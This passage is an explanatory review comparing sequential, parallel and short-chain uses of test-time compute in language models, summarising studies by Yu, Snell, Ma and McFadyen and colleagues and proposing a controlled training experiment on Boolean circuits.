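Attempts can also run in sequence while each stays the same length. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) study a method that scores each answer and adds the high-scoring ones to the prompt before the next attempt. They assume that a language model has learned a mixture of ways of answering, and that successive answers in a training sequence all use the same way. Under these assumptions, a good answer in the prompt makes the model more likely to continue in the same way.

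Suppose a model has 100 equally common ways of answering, and only one ever earns a high score. That one earns a high score half the time and produces the best possible answer 1% of the time. Independent sampling finds the best answer once in 10,000 attempts. Sequential filtering takes about 200 attempts to find a high-scoring answer. The model then uses only the way of answering that produced it, and finds the best answer after about 100 more attempts.

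Yu and colleagues prove that no independent sampling method can match the best sequential method when the ways of answering differ. Their algorithm saves samples only on hard problems, where independent sampling would need more attempts than it takes to collect a few good examples. They assume for the theorem that a high score reliably identifies the best way of answering. If the scorer is wrong, the method can reinforce the mistake.

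In tests with two small Qwen3 models, filtering beat best-of-N sampling on mathematics and science questions, but the other methods caught up on three of the five question sets as the number of answers increased. Keeping all earlier answers in the prompt was slightly worse than independent sampling on the easier levels of MATH but better on the two hardest.

In this theory, the computation is shallow enough for one attempt, unlike the one in the bridge graph, and information about which approach earns a high score passes from one answer to the next. Training on the highest-scoring answers could put that information into the weights, at least where the model can tell from the question which approach is suitable.

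Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, had reported a different effect of difficulty. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 to revise its own answers to MATH problems. On easier questions, a series of revisions was often the better use of computation, since the first answer tended to be on the right track. On harder questions, which may require trying different approaches, independent answers or a search over partial solutions did better. Choosing the method by difficulty took about a quarter of the computation to match plain best-of-N sampling, not counting the computation used to estimate difficulty. On the hardest questions, extra computation of either kind helped very little.

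The two studies define difficulty differently. Snell and colleagues sorted questions by how often their model solved them in 2,048 attempts, while Yu and colleagues used the difficulty levels that come with the MATH dataset. Snell and colleagues also trained their model to revise its answers, whereas Yu and colleagues only gave their models earlier answers as examples. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so neither result supports a general rule about which problems suit sequential attempts.

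### Short answers from a model trained to think at length

The strongest evidence for short attempts comes from Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. They used a 32-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The model normally writes a long thinking section and then a worked solution. When they inserted a ready-made thinking section containing only a statement that the thinking was finished, the model went straight to the solution.

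On two collections of formal theorem-proving problems, the model did as well without thinking as with it, and used less than a third of the tokens. In mathematics and programming, it did worse without thinking when given one attempt, but caught up when both versions had many attempts and one correct answer was enough. When Ma and colleagues limited the number of tokens, the short version often scored higher. With 700 tokens, it scored 51.3% on problems from a 2023 American mathematics competition, while the version that thought first scored 28.9%. With about 3,500 tokens, thinking first was better for a single attempt, but the short version did better with two or more.

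Ma and colleagues tested short attempts on theorem proving, where a program can check each proof. Sampling several short answers and keeping one that passed was as accurate as a single full chain, with a seventh of the waiting time and a quarter of the total tokens. Without a checker, the gains were smaller. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, at least one short answer was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for attempts that began by thinking. When the best available method was used to select an answer, the scores were 33.3% and 30.0%, a difference of one problem.

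The short version still wrote out its solution step by step, but it omitted the search before the solution, in which such models try an approach, check it, abandon it and try another. Much of that search doesn't need to be serial. Ten samples can try ten unrelated approaches at the same time, and a developer can then train the model on the approach that worked. The results support replacing this search with samples, but they don't show whether samples could also replace the steps within a solution that depend on earlier ones.

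The low-budget results also favour the short version because Ma and colleagues stopped the model at the token limit and made it answer immediately. A model that has learned to think for thousands of tokens may have barely begun after 700, while the short version has already written most of its solution. On programming problems, where removing the thinking section saved few tokens, thinking was better even at low budgets.

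### Ten attempts on one budget

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tested six larger models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026 (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). They compared one attempt given a full token budget to ten attempts given a tenth of it each. They counted a task as solved if any attempt produced a correct answer.

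The table shows the average percentages of tasks solved at the largest budget. The last column shows the number of model pairs, out of 15, in which the newer model gained less from ten attempts than the older one, as implied by the rank correlations in the paper.

| Benchmark | Budget (tokens) | One attempt | Ten attempts | Budget at which ten attempts overtake one | Newer model gained less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
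| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9–10 million | 12 of 15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 5 million | 41.7 | 60.6 | about 219,000 | 11 of 15 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 10 million | 50.1 | 78.4 | about 23,000 | 11 of 15 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 30 million | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23–30 million | 10 of 15 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5–10 million | 13 of 15 |

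Splitting the budget helped a lot on the two benchmarks where the model just answers a question. On the other three, which involve tools and an environment that changes as the model works, ten attempts beat a single attempt only near the largest budget. Like Mirtaheri and colleagues, McFadyen and colleagues conclude that extra attempts help only once each has enough tokens to make progress.

Several features of the comparison make the gains from splitting look larger than they are. Counting ten attempts as a success if any one is correct assumes a perfect way of choosing among them. The ten attempts together had the same token limit as the single attempt, but an attempt ended early if the model kept repeating the same answer. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, 98% of attempts ended this way, so ten attempts could use tokens that a single attempt left unused. On HealthBench, a language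 model graded the answers with large random errors. McFadyen and colleagues found these errors as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but taking the best of ten scores favors those that errors raised, so the result is too high on average.

On FrontierMath, the three newest models solved fewer tasks with ten attempts than with one, and Opus 4.6 also did worse with ten on TerminalBench. McFadyen and colleagues infer that newer models often do better with a single long attempt. A model that already solves more tasks in one attempt also has less to gain from additional attempts. The trend is suggestive at best, since it rests on six models and the FrontierMath sample has only twelve tasks.

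These attempts are also far longer than the short chains in the theorems. A tenth of 10 million tokens is a million, which is enough for many rounds of reasoning and tool use. A single attempt could also submit up to 999 answers, so it could include many tries. The study therefore compares mixtures of serial and parallel work, and it doesn't show whether more samples can replace the steps that a problem requires.

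### Training a separate model for each budget

The effects of training and method are hard to separate in all of these experiments. Mirtaheri and colleagues' networks could search only if their training had included searches. Ma and colleagues cut short a model that had learned to write at length, and Snell and colleagues had trained theirs to revise. Models trained mainly on long attempts may gain less from repeated sampling, even on tasks that suit it. Chow and colleagues, by contrast, raised the success of repeated sampling by training models to produce good sets of attempts.

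A controlled test would start three copies of one model from the same weights and train each to use 4,096 tokens in a different way. One would learn to write a single chain of that length, another to write 16 chains of 256 tokens, and the third to write 256 chains of 16 tokens. All would get the same amount of training, and the copies with shorter chains would learn to vary their attempts. Boolean circuits would again be a suitable task, with about twenty output bits each so that a random guess succeeds only about once in a million tries. For comparison, a second task could be to find a correct answer among many independent possibilities that are easy to check, where many short attempts should do well.

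Researchers would score the short attempts twice, once with a perfect checker picking the answer and once with the model choosing, and count the tokens used. They would mainly measure how many short attempts it takes to match the long chain as the circuits get deeper. If the number stays about the same, short attempts can replace steps on this task, and training on the correct attempts should let a single short attempt succeed on new circuits of the same depth. If the number multiplies with every few extra levels, the model is only guessing at the missing steps, and there will soon be too few correct attempts to train on.
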